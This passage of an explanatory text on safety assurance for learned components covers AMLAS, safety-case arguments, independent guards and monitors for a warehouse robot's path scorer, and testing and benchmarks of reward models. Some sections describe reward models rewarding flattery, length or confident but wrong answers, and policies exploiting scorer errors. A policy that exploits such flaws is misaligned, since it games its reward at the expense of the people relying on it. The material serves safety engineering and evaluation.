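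Freezing the model makes the deployment argument easier to maintain, provided the company controls it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on language models that another company can update without notice. If the warehouse scorer used such a service, the robot's owner would need a guaranteed fixed version, or an update could suddenly make the argument out of date.

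Teams have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment adviser, an emergency braking system for pedestrians and a wildfire alert system. In the sepsis project, defining the scope and requirements was difficult, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to decide together which treatments were unsafe. These projects show that people can carry out the process, but not that it reduces accidents. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the four data properties in terms of safety.

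### What changes for reinforcement learning

AMLAS is mainly for models trained offline on labelled examples, but a reinforcement learning policy produces its own training data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of the method for such policies.

A single action, such as turning left, is often neither safe nor unsafe by itself, so the requirements apply to sequences of actions. The largest change is in data management, where three plans replace the three data sets. The training plan describes how the policy will learn, including any simulator used, and the internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate it. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The four data properties now apply to the simulator. For example, it must reproduce the real vehicle's movements and cover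 the conditions the vehicle will meet.

The developers record the reward function in the development log. They can use the reward during training to see whether the policy is learning, but they need other measurements to judge its safety. AMLAS-RL's example uses a reward function written by hand. If a learned reward model replaced it, an assessor would learn very little from a log entry, and the company would need a separate AMLAS argument for that model.

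The case study is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It starts each mission with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The positions of the vehicle, the goal, eight unsafe zones and an obstacle are random, and the vehicle detects them with three sets of 16 range sensors. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and gets a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone or 10 for hitting the obstacle.

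The developers tested the trained vehicle on 1,000 random missions. The verification team ran another 500 random missions and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, which it then analysed with a model checker.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
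|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No mission over 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the paper advises returning to the data management stage. The failure is good evidence for having an independent team write targeted tests, because the developers' random missions had not revealed the problem.

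The passes are less convincing. In the random verification, the vehicle reached the goal in 304 of 500 missions. It needed 300, and a margin of four missions is too small to establish that its true success rate is above 60%. The unsafe-zone requirement limits the steps spent in unsafe zones on each mission, but the tests report an average across missions. A vehicle that spent 31 steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and none on the rest would average 15.5, even though half its missions broke the limit.

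The printed formulas also contain two apparent errors. The reward formula subtracts a cost that already has a minus sign, which would reward collisions and train the policy to crash. The model-checking properties swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results suggest that the software used the correct versions, but an assessor should still compare the reward function in the log with the code.

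This vehicle could crash harmlessly in a simulator, but some training runs could do damage themselves. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. A safety case for such a run would have to be ready before training resumed.

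### The argument for the warehouse robot

A short argument for the frozen scorer might look like the one below. The planner now adds the option of standing still to its 64 candidate paths, and the acceptable error rates come from the hazard analysis. "Open" marks an assumption that the listed evidence cannot settle.

- **Claim: the chosen path does not endanger people.**
  - *Context:* one warehouse, one version of the planner, and one frozen bundle of weights, code and hardware.
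  - *Strategy:* consider each way in which the robot could end up on a dangerous path.
  - **Claim: the robot always has a safe option.**
    - *Evidence:* a code review and tests show that the planner always offers standing still.
    - *Open:* standing still is safe wherever the robot happens to be.
  - **Claim: the scorer rarely ranks a dangerous path above every safe option.**
    - *Evidence:* test results on 10,000 held-out paths that people have labelled.
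    - *Open:* the labellers recognised every kind of danger.
    - *Open:* the winner among 64 paths is no more likely to be overrated than a path drawn at random.
    - *Open:* future jobs will resemble those that produced the test paths.
  - **Claim: the scorer in the robot ranks paths as the tested model did.**
    - *Evidence:* a matching hash for the bundle, and a comparison of scores on the robot's own hardware.
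    - *Open:* the conversion causes no larger changes on untested paths.
  - **Claim: a path that was safe when the robot chose it stays safe while the robot drives it.**
    - *Evidence:* none from the scorer's tests.
    - *Open:* nobody steps into the path after the robot has chosen it.

Having the same people label another 10,000 paths under the same instructions would add little support for most of these assumptions. If the labellers don't know that forklifts reverse out of a side door, they will mark paths past that door as safe, however many they label.

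The assumption about the winning path is particularly doubtful, because choosing the highest of 64 scores favours paths that the model overrates. The company could get better evidence by running complete jobs and having people label the winning paths. Those labels would still depend on what the labellers recognised as dangerous.

### Attacking the argument

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates at the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates use Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a notation similar to GSN. They also include *defeaters*, which are stated reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it.

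For the warehouse scorer, a log showing that severe overratings exceeded the agreed rate would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater would be the discovery that the developers had used the 10,000 test paths to choose among three versions of the scorer. The chosen version might still be good enough, but the paths would no longer be held-out data, so the test result could be too favourable.

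In the templates, each step of the reasoning also needs a *side claim* to justify it. The main step in the robot's argument divides danger into several causes, so its side claim is that the list of causes is complete. A reviewer could challenge this claim by pointing out that a badly loaded shelf might topple onto someone even when the robot follows a good path. The company would then have to add a claim about loading, or state that another part of the robot's safety case covers it.

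Another reviewer might notice that the labellers worked from floor plans that did not show a glass door. The company could ask a safety officer to walk a sample of the routes and label them again. If the new labels matched the old ones, there would be less reason to doubt the old ones. If they did not, the evidence would be faulty, and the company would need to relabel the test set and probably the training data.

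Evidence also has to be trustworthy, and the templates treat this separately from what the evidence is supposed to show. For example, the test report might describe version 12 of the bundle when the robot runs version 13. A version record would resolve that doubt, but a reviewer could then ask how anyone knows the record is accurate. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this questioning can go on indefinitely. At some point the assessor has to decide that the remaining doubt is too small to matter.

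If the company cannot answer a defeater, it may have to weaken its claim. It could claim that the scorer is acceptable only at night, when nobody works in the aisles, or that the robot endangers people no more often than the forklift drivers it replaces. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often compare AI systems with existing human or automated systems that never received formal certification. Such a comparison is easier to test, but it cannot show that the risk is acceptable if nobody knows how dangerous the drivers were.

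### Moving the strict claim to a simpler part

The open assumptions are a serious problem when only the scorer keeps the robot away from people. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend putting conventionally engineered *guards* around learned components. The strict safety claim then depends mainly on the guard, and the system can have strong assurance with only weak assumptions about the learned component.

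The warehouse company could add a monitor that brakes whenever a laser scanner detects an object within a certain distance. Suppose the robot travels at *v* = 2 metres per second, takes *t* = 0.25 seconds to react, and then brakes at *a* = 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres

The robot takes 1.25 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers about 1.9 metres. The monitor must therefore start braking while the gap is still at least 3.4 metres. If the scanner can see only 1 metre around a corner, the robot must already have slowed to about 0.5 metres per second.

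This rule is easy to check, unlike one such as "choose considerate paths". Engineers can measure the braking distance with a full load and test the scanner with objects of different sizes. They don't need to know how the scorer works, because the rule applies to every path. The same monitor could protect people from a policy trained against the reward model.

The remaining safety claim about the scorer would be that it does not make the monitor intervene more often than the hazard analysis allows. The company could support this claim by measuring how often the monitor intervenes, instead of showing that the scorer recognises every danger.

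The arrangement requires the monitor to be independent of the scorer and to share no sensor or power supply with it. It also requires *partitioning*, which prevents a fault in the scorer's software from delaying or changing the monitor's commands. Engineers should also look for physical conditions that could make both fail. For example, an oil spill could make the scorer overrate a path and also lengthen the braking distance beyond what the monitor assumes.

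The monitor also needs a safe action that it can take in time. A robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight must switch to a simpler controller. The AMLAS-RL case study proposes a similar safeguard that would replace a dangerous action with a predefined safe one.

Some guards cannot work without machine learning. A warehouse robot can brake for a person or a cardboard box without telling them apart, though it will sometimes stop unnecessarily. A car on a motorway can't brake hard for every plastic bag, so its guard may need a learned model to recognise what is ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty. Such a guard would no longer be fully conventional, and part of the original assurance problem would return, but the guard can still be worth having if its learned part has an easier task than the main system.

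The Adelard templates divide monitoring among three guards. In the warehouse, the environmental guard could check that the lighting is within the permitted range, the health guard that the sensors are working, and the behaviour guard that the robot keeps its stopping distance.

A monitor can enforce only written rules. For example, the company could use a map to keep robots from parking in front of fire exits. Behaviour that no written rule covers, such as not startling or crowding people, would still depend on the scorer. This is acceptable if the scorer's errors there cause only minor harm. If crowding could push a worker into moving machinery, the company would need another safeguard, such as keeping robots out of that aisle while people are in it.

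### Confirmation bias and unquantified confidence

Critics often say that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because a company begins with the conclusion that its product is safe and collects evidence to support it. The usual example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which undermined its safety case.

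Defeaters are one response, because they require the company to record reasons against its own claims. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which is an attempt to refute the claim. In the AMLAS-RL case study, targeted tests found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed, which shows how useful independent scrutiny can be. These methods work less well if the critics report to the manager who wants to ship the robot, or if the developers can decide which criticisms count. An assessor should therefore ask who raised the defeaters and what happened to those the company rejected.

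Critics also object that a safety case can end in a confident sentence without saying how confident anyone should be. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a form of logic that separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and updates confidence in the argument while the system operates. In the standard version of this logic, *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations give:

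belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Suppose safety officers check 8 of the robot's winning paths and find all of them safe. The formula gives a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If they check 98 paths and all are safe, the belief is 0.98 and the uncertainty 0.02, because there is more evidence. If the officers later found dangerous paths, disbelief would rise and the company could withdraw the robot before anyone was hurt.

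Confidence in the whole argument is much harder to calculate. Suppose the argument needs four claims to be true and each has a probability of 0.95. If the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is about 0.81. If the company doesn't know how they depend on one another, it can say only that this probability lies between 0.80 and 0.95. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) addresses the general problem of calculating confidence in an argument from its parts. Bloomfield and colleagues regard the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic and expect a qualitative judgement in many cases.

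A formula also can't account for a danger that nobody has thought of. The officers' 98 checks would support a belief of 0.98 even if all the officers had overlooked the same unguarded pit. The company should therefore list its open assumptions beside any confidence figure and explain the source of any probability it gives them.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, concentrates on the causes of uncertainty in these arguments. It identifies extensions to conventional assurance that may go some way towards closing the gap between AI-based systems and other safety-critical systems if developers combine them in one framework. Looking for causes is useful for the warehouse scorer because its open assumptions need different remedies. More test paths would reduce the uncertainty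 from a small sample, but reducing uncertainty about what counts as dangerous requires a better definition and people who know the warehouse.

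## Unit tests for a learned model

A unit test runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct answer. For example, a function that calculates the warehouse robot's stopping distance should return 1.5 metres for a speed of 2 metres per second. If it does, the function is right for that input.

Testers usually conclude more than that, for two good reasons. The specification, here the formula d = vt + v²/(2a), gives the correct answer for every speed, so they can check the code at any speed they choose. The same few lines of code also handle every speed, so a mistake in implementing the formula would probably show up at 2 metres per second as well as at 1.7.

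Testers of a learned scorer have neither advantage. No formula gives the right ranking of 64 paths, so each expected answer must come from another source, usually a person's judgement. A correct ranking in one aisle is also only weak evidence about the next, because thousands of weights combine differently for each input. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario, so testers need a way to judge whether their tests cover enough.

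### Why structural coverage says little about a network

For ordinary code, structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. DO-178C requires a strict version, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for level A software. Suppose the robot brakes if a person is ahead and the robot is moving, or if someone has pressed the emergency button. The tests must show that changing any one of these three conditions alone can change the decision. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough. If no test can show this for a condition, either a requirement is missing or the code contains something that no requirement calls for.

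The code that runs a neural network contains few decisions. It mostly multiplies and adds, and a typical network also replaces negative intermediate results with zero. A test with one ordinary input therefore executes nearly all of the code. Code coverage would be the same with random weights, so it gives almost no information about what the network learned.

Testers could instead treat each neuron as a decision that is "on" when its result is positive and "off" otherwise. MC/DC would then require every neuron to be on in one test and off in another. In the best case, two inputs could achieve this. Requiring every combination would be far too strict, because even 100 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on-off patterns.

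DeepXplore, a 2017 paper on a testing tool of the same name, proposed neuron coverage as a useful measure between these extremes. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. The idea was that inactive neurons might hold untested behaviour, so inputs that activated them might reveal new faults.

Later experiments gave little support to this idea. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs to raise neuron coverage, and reported in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that these test sets found fewer defects. The inputs also looked less natural and pushed the networks towards particular answers. The networks were not reward models, but tests of a reward model could also reach high coverage and miss defects. In the warehouse, a hundred ordinary paths might activate 95% of the scorer's neurons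 without any passing a fire exit. Very low neuron coverage could still be a sign that the test inputs are too alike.

A list of situations is a better guide to coverage here. The company can count how many test jobs involve fire exits, blind corners, wet floors and people carrying ladders, and see which combinations are missing.

### Tests that need only part of a specification

People who cannot rank every set of paths can still be sure about particular cases and how certain changes should affect the ranking. Testers can use this knowledge to build several kinds of test.

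Regression tests use fixed cases with known answers, often cases an earlier version got wrong. The company might store 200 jobs with the correct winner and the score the frozen model gave each path. Because the weights do not change, any difference in the scores beyond numerical noise must come from something else in the bundle, such as a sensor driver or a software library. These tests take little enough computation to run after every maintenance update.

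In an invariance test, the testers change something that should not matter and check that the ranking stays the same. In a directional test, they make a change with a known effect and check for that effect. For example, adding a collision to a path must lower the path's score. Software engineers call both *metamorphic tests* because they check how two outputs relate, without needing the correct value of either.

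Directional tests of a reward model can mislead because the zero point of the scores can differ from job to job. Adding a person to the aisle creates a different job, so if the same path then scores higher, that is not necessarily an error. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the scene the same and changing the path, or by measuring each path's score relative to the score for standing still.

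Boundary tests come from the hazard analysis. Engineers take a limit, such as the highest safe speed at a blind corner, and create cases just above and below it. Programmers do the same for ordinary code, where mistakes often occur at the edges of a range.

### Three tests for the warehouse scorer

The tests below assume that the scorer reads the text of each job ticket as well as data about the paths, and that standing still is always an option. If the scores of two test paths differ by less than the 0.04 margin, conversion could reverse their order. The other numbers are invented.

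| Test | Inputs | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance: rewording a ticket must not change the choice | 500 jobs, each with its original ticket and four rewordings that two people have checked for the same meaning | The same path wins with all five tickets. If the two leading scores were within 0.04 of each other, either path may win, but no rewording may make a dangerous path win |
| Direction: adding a collision must lower the score | 300 scenes with a person standing in an aisle. Each has a good path around the person and a copy that differs only in passing through the place where the person stands | In all 300 scenes, the copy scores more than 0.04 below both the good path and standing still |
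| Boundary: the robot must slow down at a blind corner | 40 corners where the scanner can see only 1 metre ahead. Each has six copies of one path, with corner speeds of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second | At all 40 corners, the three faster copies score below the three slower ones and below standing still |

The boundary test uses the braking figures from the previous section. At speed *v*, the robot travels 0.25v + v²/4 metres before stopping, while a person walking towards it covers 1.5 × (0.25 + v/2) metres. The distances add up to 1 metre when *v* is about 0.55 metres per second, so 0.5 is just safe and 0.6 is just too fast.

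The company can demand a perfect result because every case is clear-cut. But passing 300 collision cases does not mean that the failure rate is zero, and working out how low a rate the result supports takes statistics. The company also needs all three tests. If the first path in the list was always safe, a scorer that gave every path the same score and picked the first one would pass the invariance test but fail the other two.

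The boundary test is probably the hardest to pass. People who compare recordings of two paths can barely see the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 metres per second, so their choices contain little information about the limit. If the scorer fails only this test, the company could leave the speed limit to the conventional monitor and stop claiming that the scorer respects it.

A programmer can correct a faulty line of code without changing the other lines, but retraining a reward model to correct one error can also change its scores on other inputs, so developers must repeat all the tests. If they add the failed cases to the training data, they also need new test cases of the same kind, because the retrained model might have learned only those particular examples.

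### How language reward models perform

Researchers have run much larger tests on reward models for language. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts in six subject areas. In five of these areas, the reward model must score the correct answer higher than three wrong ones, so random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them.

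The sixth area, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A similar test would be useful for the warehouse, where several paths may be equally good and a strong preference for one would be unjustified.

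The table shows the 2025 results for the highest-scoring model (a dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters) and for Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge.

| Area | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Answers without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Answers that obey a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
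| Maths | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Suitable compliance or refusal | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers that stay on the subject | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | All the correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The average gives each area equal weight, regardless of how much harm an error there could cause. A company that needs a reward model to enforce exact instructions should look at the score of 66.3 in that area and ignore the average of 84.1.

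Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on its predecessor, RewardBench, which used pairs of answers. Harder questions may explain only part of the drop, because a model must now rank the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. If a reward model gets 90% of pairs right and its errors are independent, it will do this only 73% of the time (0.9³). Errors on the same prompt are probably related, which would make this effect smaller. By the same arithmetic, if the robot has one good path and 63 dangerous ones, a scorer that gets 99.9% of pairs right would still rank a dangerous path first about 6% of the time.

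*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content without being affected by differences in style. It covered nearly 40 models, and even the best scored close to random guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. A reward model with this weakness might score a confident, neatly formatted mistake above a plain correct answer.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about invariance. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change to the questions and answers of the original RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation, and renamed variables in computer code. Because some changes might make an answer slightly worse, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side, they usually made the same change to both answers and checked whether the reward model still scored the right one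 higher.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of a benchmark. All ten lost accuracy, and some did worse than random guessing on certain changes. In the original maths questions, every correct solution put its final answer in a box and every wrong solution put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently relied partly on the format, and ordinary test questions could not reveal this because they had the same pattern.

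The conventional reward model that scored highest of the seven on the original questions no longer scored highest under 18 of the 28 changes. A buyer choosing by benchmark score could therefore have picked a different model because of a change that should not matter.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores. If *s* is the rating in the training data for a prompt x, training minimises the average of:

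(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

A larger α puts more weight on consistency. On a set of subtle conversation questions, this cut the average accuracy lost when the questions were changed from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, and it also helped with kinds of change the model had not trained on. However, accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. For safety questions, accuracy was lower even on the changed versions, at 73.1% compared with 75.3%. An assessor who saw only the improved consistency would have missed the lower accuracy.

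More recent tests have found similar weaknesses. *Reward Auditor* (2025) adds disturbances such as a meaningless username after the instruction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers. A correction applied after training reduced the biases it targeted without degrading reward quality, but developers can only target biases they have already found.

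*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) is the closest match to the warehouse. It tests models that judge a robot's recorded behaviour against a written instruction. It rewords the instruction by replacing words, rearranging the sentence, or switching between describing the action and describing the goal. After the last kind of rewording, models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Reward models trained specifically for robots were much more stable. The benchmark also treats accuracy and stability as separate properties, because a model can be more accurate on average and still react more to wording.

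### Whether a benchmark score predicts later results

The evidence that high test scores predict good performance in use is much stronger for reward models that choose among finished outputs than for those used to train a policy.

In *best-of-n selection*, a system generates n outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, as the warehouse robot does with its paths. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tasks, then used each of 113 reward models to pick one answer per question. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the answers it picked was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

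They used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. They do not give a single correlation for these runs, but the one calculated from their listed results is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models. Three of the reward models were deliberately bad, trained on data with the preferences reversed. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.72.

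Four of the 17 show how this can happen. The selection and training columns use different sets of tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a column. The policy scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Result of best-of-16 selection | Result of PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a different base model from the policy | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on the same model as the policy | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
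| Built on the same model, with a lower benchmark score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at selecting answers, but training with it barely improved the policy. The third reward model scored 23 points lower and produced a much better policy. Malik and colleagues found that training suffered when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts. Among well-matched reward models, those scoring from about 50 to 69 gave nearly the same result, so the benchmark could be used to rule out very bad ones but was little help in choosing among the rest.

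*RM-Bench* claims that its scores correlate strongly with policy performance. But in Malik and colleagues' results, the three reward models with the highest RM-Bench scores all had a different base model from the policy, and each produced a worse policy than any of the nine well-matched reward models did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had also found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

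*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences. Its rankings of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their rankings in best-of-n selection and 0.37 with their rankings after PPO, where 0 means no consistent relationship between two rankings. The benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93 on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Reporting only the NDCG scores would make the benchmark look much more predictive.

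The warehouse company therefore needs separate evidence for each use of the scorer. Results from using it to select paths in the robot would be weak evidence of how well it trains a new policy. The correlation of 0.87 helps a buyer compare reward models but does not give the failure rate of any one of them, and a safety claim about a frozen model needs that rate on the company's own jobs. Optimising against a scorer can also expose errors that were rare in the test data.

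### When the labellers disagree

All of these results depend on someone's judgment of which answer is better. Malik and colleagues removed many of the cases where that was doubtful. For factual questions, they had two language models check the answers and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. They also left out some categories of safety question because people still debate how a model should respond. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they apply mainly to questions with a settled answer, and a reward model in use will also have to score responses to questions without one.

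A company that keeps doubtful cases has to allow for errors in its labels. Suppose two people independently judge the same pairs of paths and agree on 80% of them. Assume that each pair has a correct answer and that each person gets it wrong with the same probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.8, which gives p ≈ 0.11

A perfect scorer would then match one person's labels only about 89% of the time. A scorer that was right on 95% of pairs would match about 85%, if its errors were unrelated to the person's, so the gap between the two scorers would look smaller than it is. No scorer could reach a pass mark of 95% just by judging pairs correctly, and one that did reach it might have learned the labellers' shared mistakes.

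A majority vote among several people reduces this kind of error if they make their mistakes independently, but it doesn't help if they want different things. If 60% of workers prefer a fast path and 40% prefer one that keeps away from their desks, no fixed ranking can agree with more than 60% of them. A scorer that passes a test based on majority labels has learned to favor the fast path over the one the minority prefers, and the test report should include this.

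The company should therefore keep the individual labels and treat disagreement about danger differently from disagreement about courtesy. If labellers disagree about whether a path is dangerous, the cautious rule from the skin-cancer example still applies, and the path counts as dangerous. If they disagree about which of two paths is more courteous, the testers could borrow the idea behind Ties and check that the scorer gives the two paths similar scores. They could reserve strict pass criteria for cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as driving into a person.

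### Whether a named sub-score measures what its name says

Some reward models output several named scores as well as a total, which may make them easier to test. If the warehouse scorer had a sub-score called "collision", the company could test that number directly. The best-documented example is ArmoRM, a language reward model with 19 such outputs, or *heads* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*).

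Each head learned to predict the ratings in a particular data set, so its name is less informative than it looks. ArmoRM has two heads for helpfulness, one trained on ratings by about 200 people in the United States and the other on ratings by GPT-4, which followed different instructions. Its only head named for safety learned from true-or-false labels on 30,000 examples. A helpfulness score is therefore roughly a prediction of the rating that head's judges would have given, including the effects of any habits they had.

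Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 scores were positively correlated with verbosity, so longer answers tended to score higher. They corrected each score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen to make the correlation with verbosity zero on one reference data set. The correlation could return on a different kind of text. The correction can also reverse a ranking. For example, one answer could score 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity, and another 0.75 and 0.4. Subtracting 0.3 times the verbosity score would change their helpfulness scores to 0.53 and 0.63, so the second answer would rank higher.

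ArmoRM then combines the corrected scores using weights that a second small network sets for each prompt. Because the weights change with the prompt, no single direction inside ArmoRM represents what it rewards. For this reason, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, uses ArmoRM as its hardest test case. The library can analyse the 19 heads separately or use their average as an approximation.

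Good overall results cannot show whether the heads' names are accurate. Wang and colleagues report that ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model they built it on. This is good evidence that the combined score works well, but it could do so even if several heads measured much the same thing, because the second network learned whatever weights best predicted people's choices.

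Testing the heads on ordinary human choices would not show whether they measure what they are meant to, either. Suppose only 10% of the pairs differ in safety. A perfect safety head would get all of those right and about half of the rest, for an accuracy of 55%, barely better than guessing. A faulty safety head that measured politeness instead could score higher if people tended to choose polite answers.

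Testers need pairs of answers that differ in the named quality and are otherwise as similar as possible. For safety, some pairs should have a long safe answer and a short unsafe one, and others the reverse, so that length cannot explain the result. Testers should then run the other heads on the same pairs. If the honesty head scores the safe answers higher as reliably as the safety head does, the test has not shown that the two heads measure different things. Testers also have to match each output to the right name. A model like ArmoRM returns a row of numbers whose names are in the documentation, and an auditor who got the order wrong would attribute the results to the wrong heads.

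An accurate sub-score can still have too little influence on the total. Suppose the warehouse scorer gave "collision" a weight of 0.05 and "speed" a weight of 0.95 in an aisle where the training data contained few people. A safe path with sub-scores of 1.0 and 0.5 would total 0.525, while a path through a person with sub-scores of 0 and 0.6 would total 0.57 and rank higher. The company would have to run its collision test on the total as well as on the sub-score. It could also take "collision" out of the total and use it to reject paths before ranking them. A cut-off would make sense if the sub-score were trained on absolute ratings, as ArmoRM's heads were.

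## How much failure-rate evidence testing can give

Testers can use the number of tests without a failure, such as the 300 scenes in the collision test, to estimate an upper limit on how often a scorer fails.

A frozen model ranks the same paths in the same order every time, apart from numerical noise, so the randomness in its failure rate comes from the jobs it is given. The failure rate *p* is the probability that the next input from real use makes the model fail. A new shift pattern in the warehouse can therefore change *p* even though the model's weights stay the same.

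### The zero-failure bound

Suppose testers draw n inputs independently from real use. Each one passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For 300 clean collision scenes the limit is about 1%, if the scenes are a random sample of the collisions that matter. If the scorer severely overrates none of the 10,000 candidate paths in the robot's test set, the limit is about 0.03% per candidate. The rate per job could be much higher, because the robot drives the highest-scoring of 64 candidates.

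The 95% means that a scorer with a failure rate above the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular scorer's failure rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor believed before the test. If the test finds failures, the limit rises to about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two.

The robot's figure of 0.0003 also depends on how often the planner proposes dangerous paths. If 1 in 200 proposed paths is dangerous, the test included only about 50 paths that the scorer could have severely overrated. A scorer that severely overrates 6% of dangerous paths (3/50) could still pass this test without a failure. If a new planner proposed dangerous paths ten times as often, the upper limit on the failure rate per proposed path would rise to 0.003.

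### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

The FAA's target for a catastrophic failure condition is about one occurrence per billion flight hours. To support that figure with the zero-failure bound, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running in parallel.

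They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is a *reliability growth model*, in which engineers fix each fault they find, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six successive versions. If that trend continued, a program handling 10 inputs a second would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a learned scorer, because retraining it to correct one error can introduce others.

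The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 inputs and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. The case for independence is especially weak for two reward models trained on the same human comparisons, since both could learn the same mistakes.

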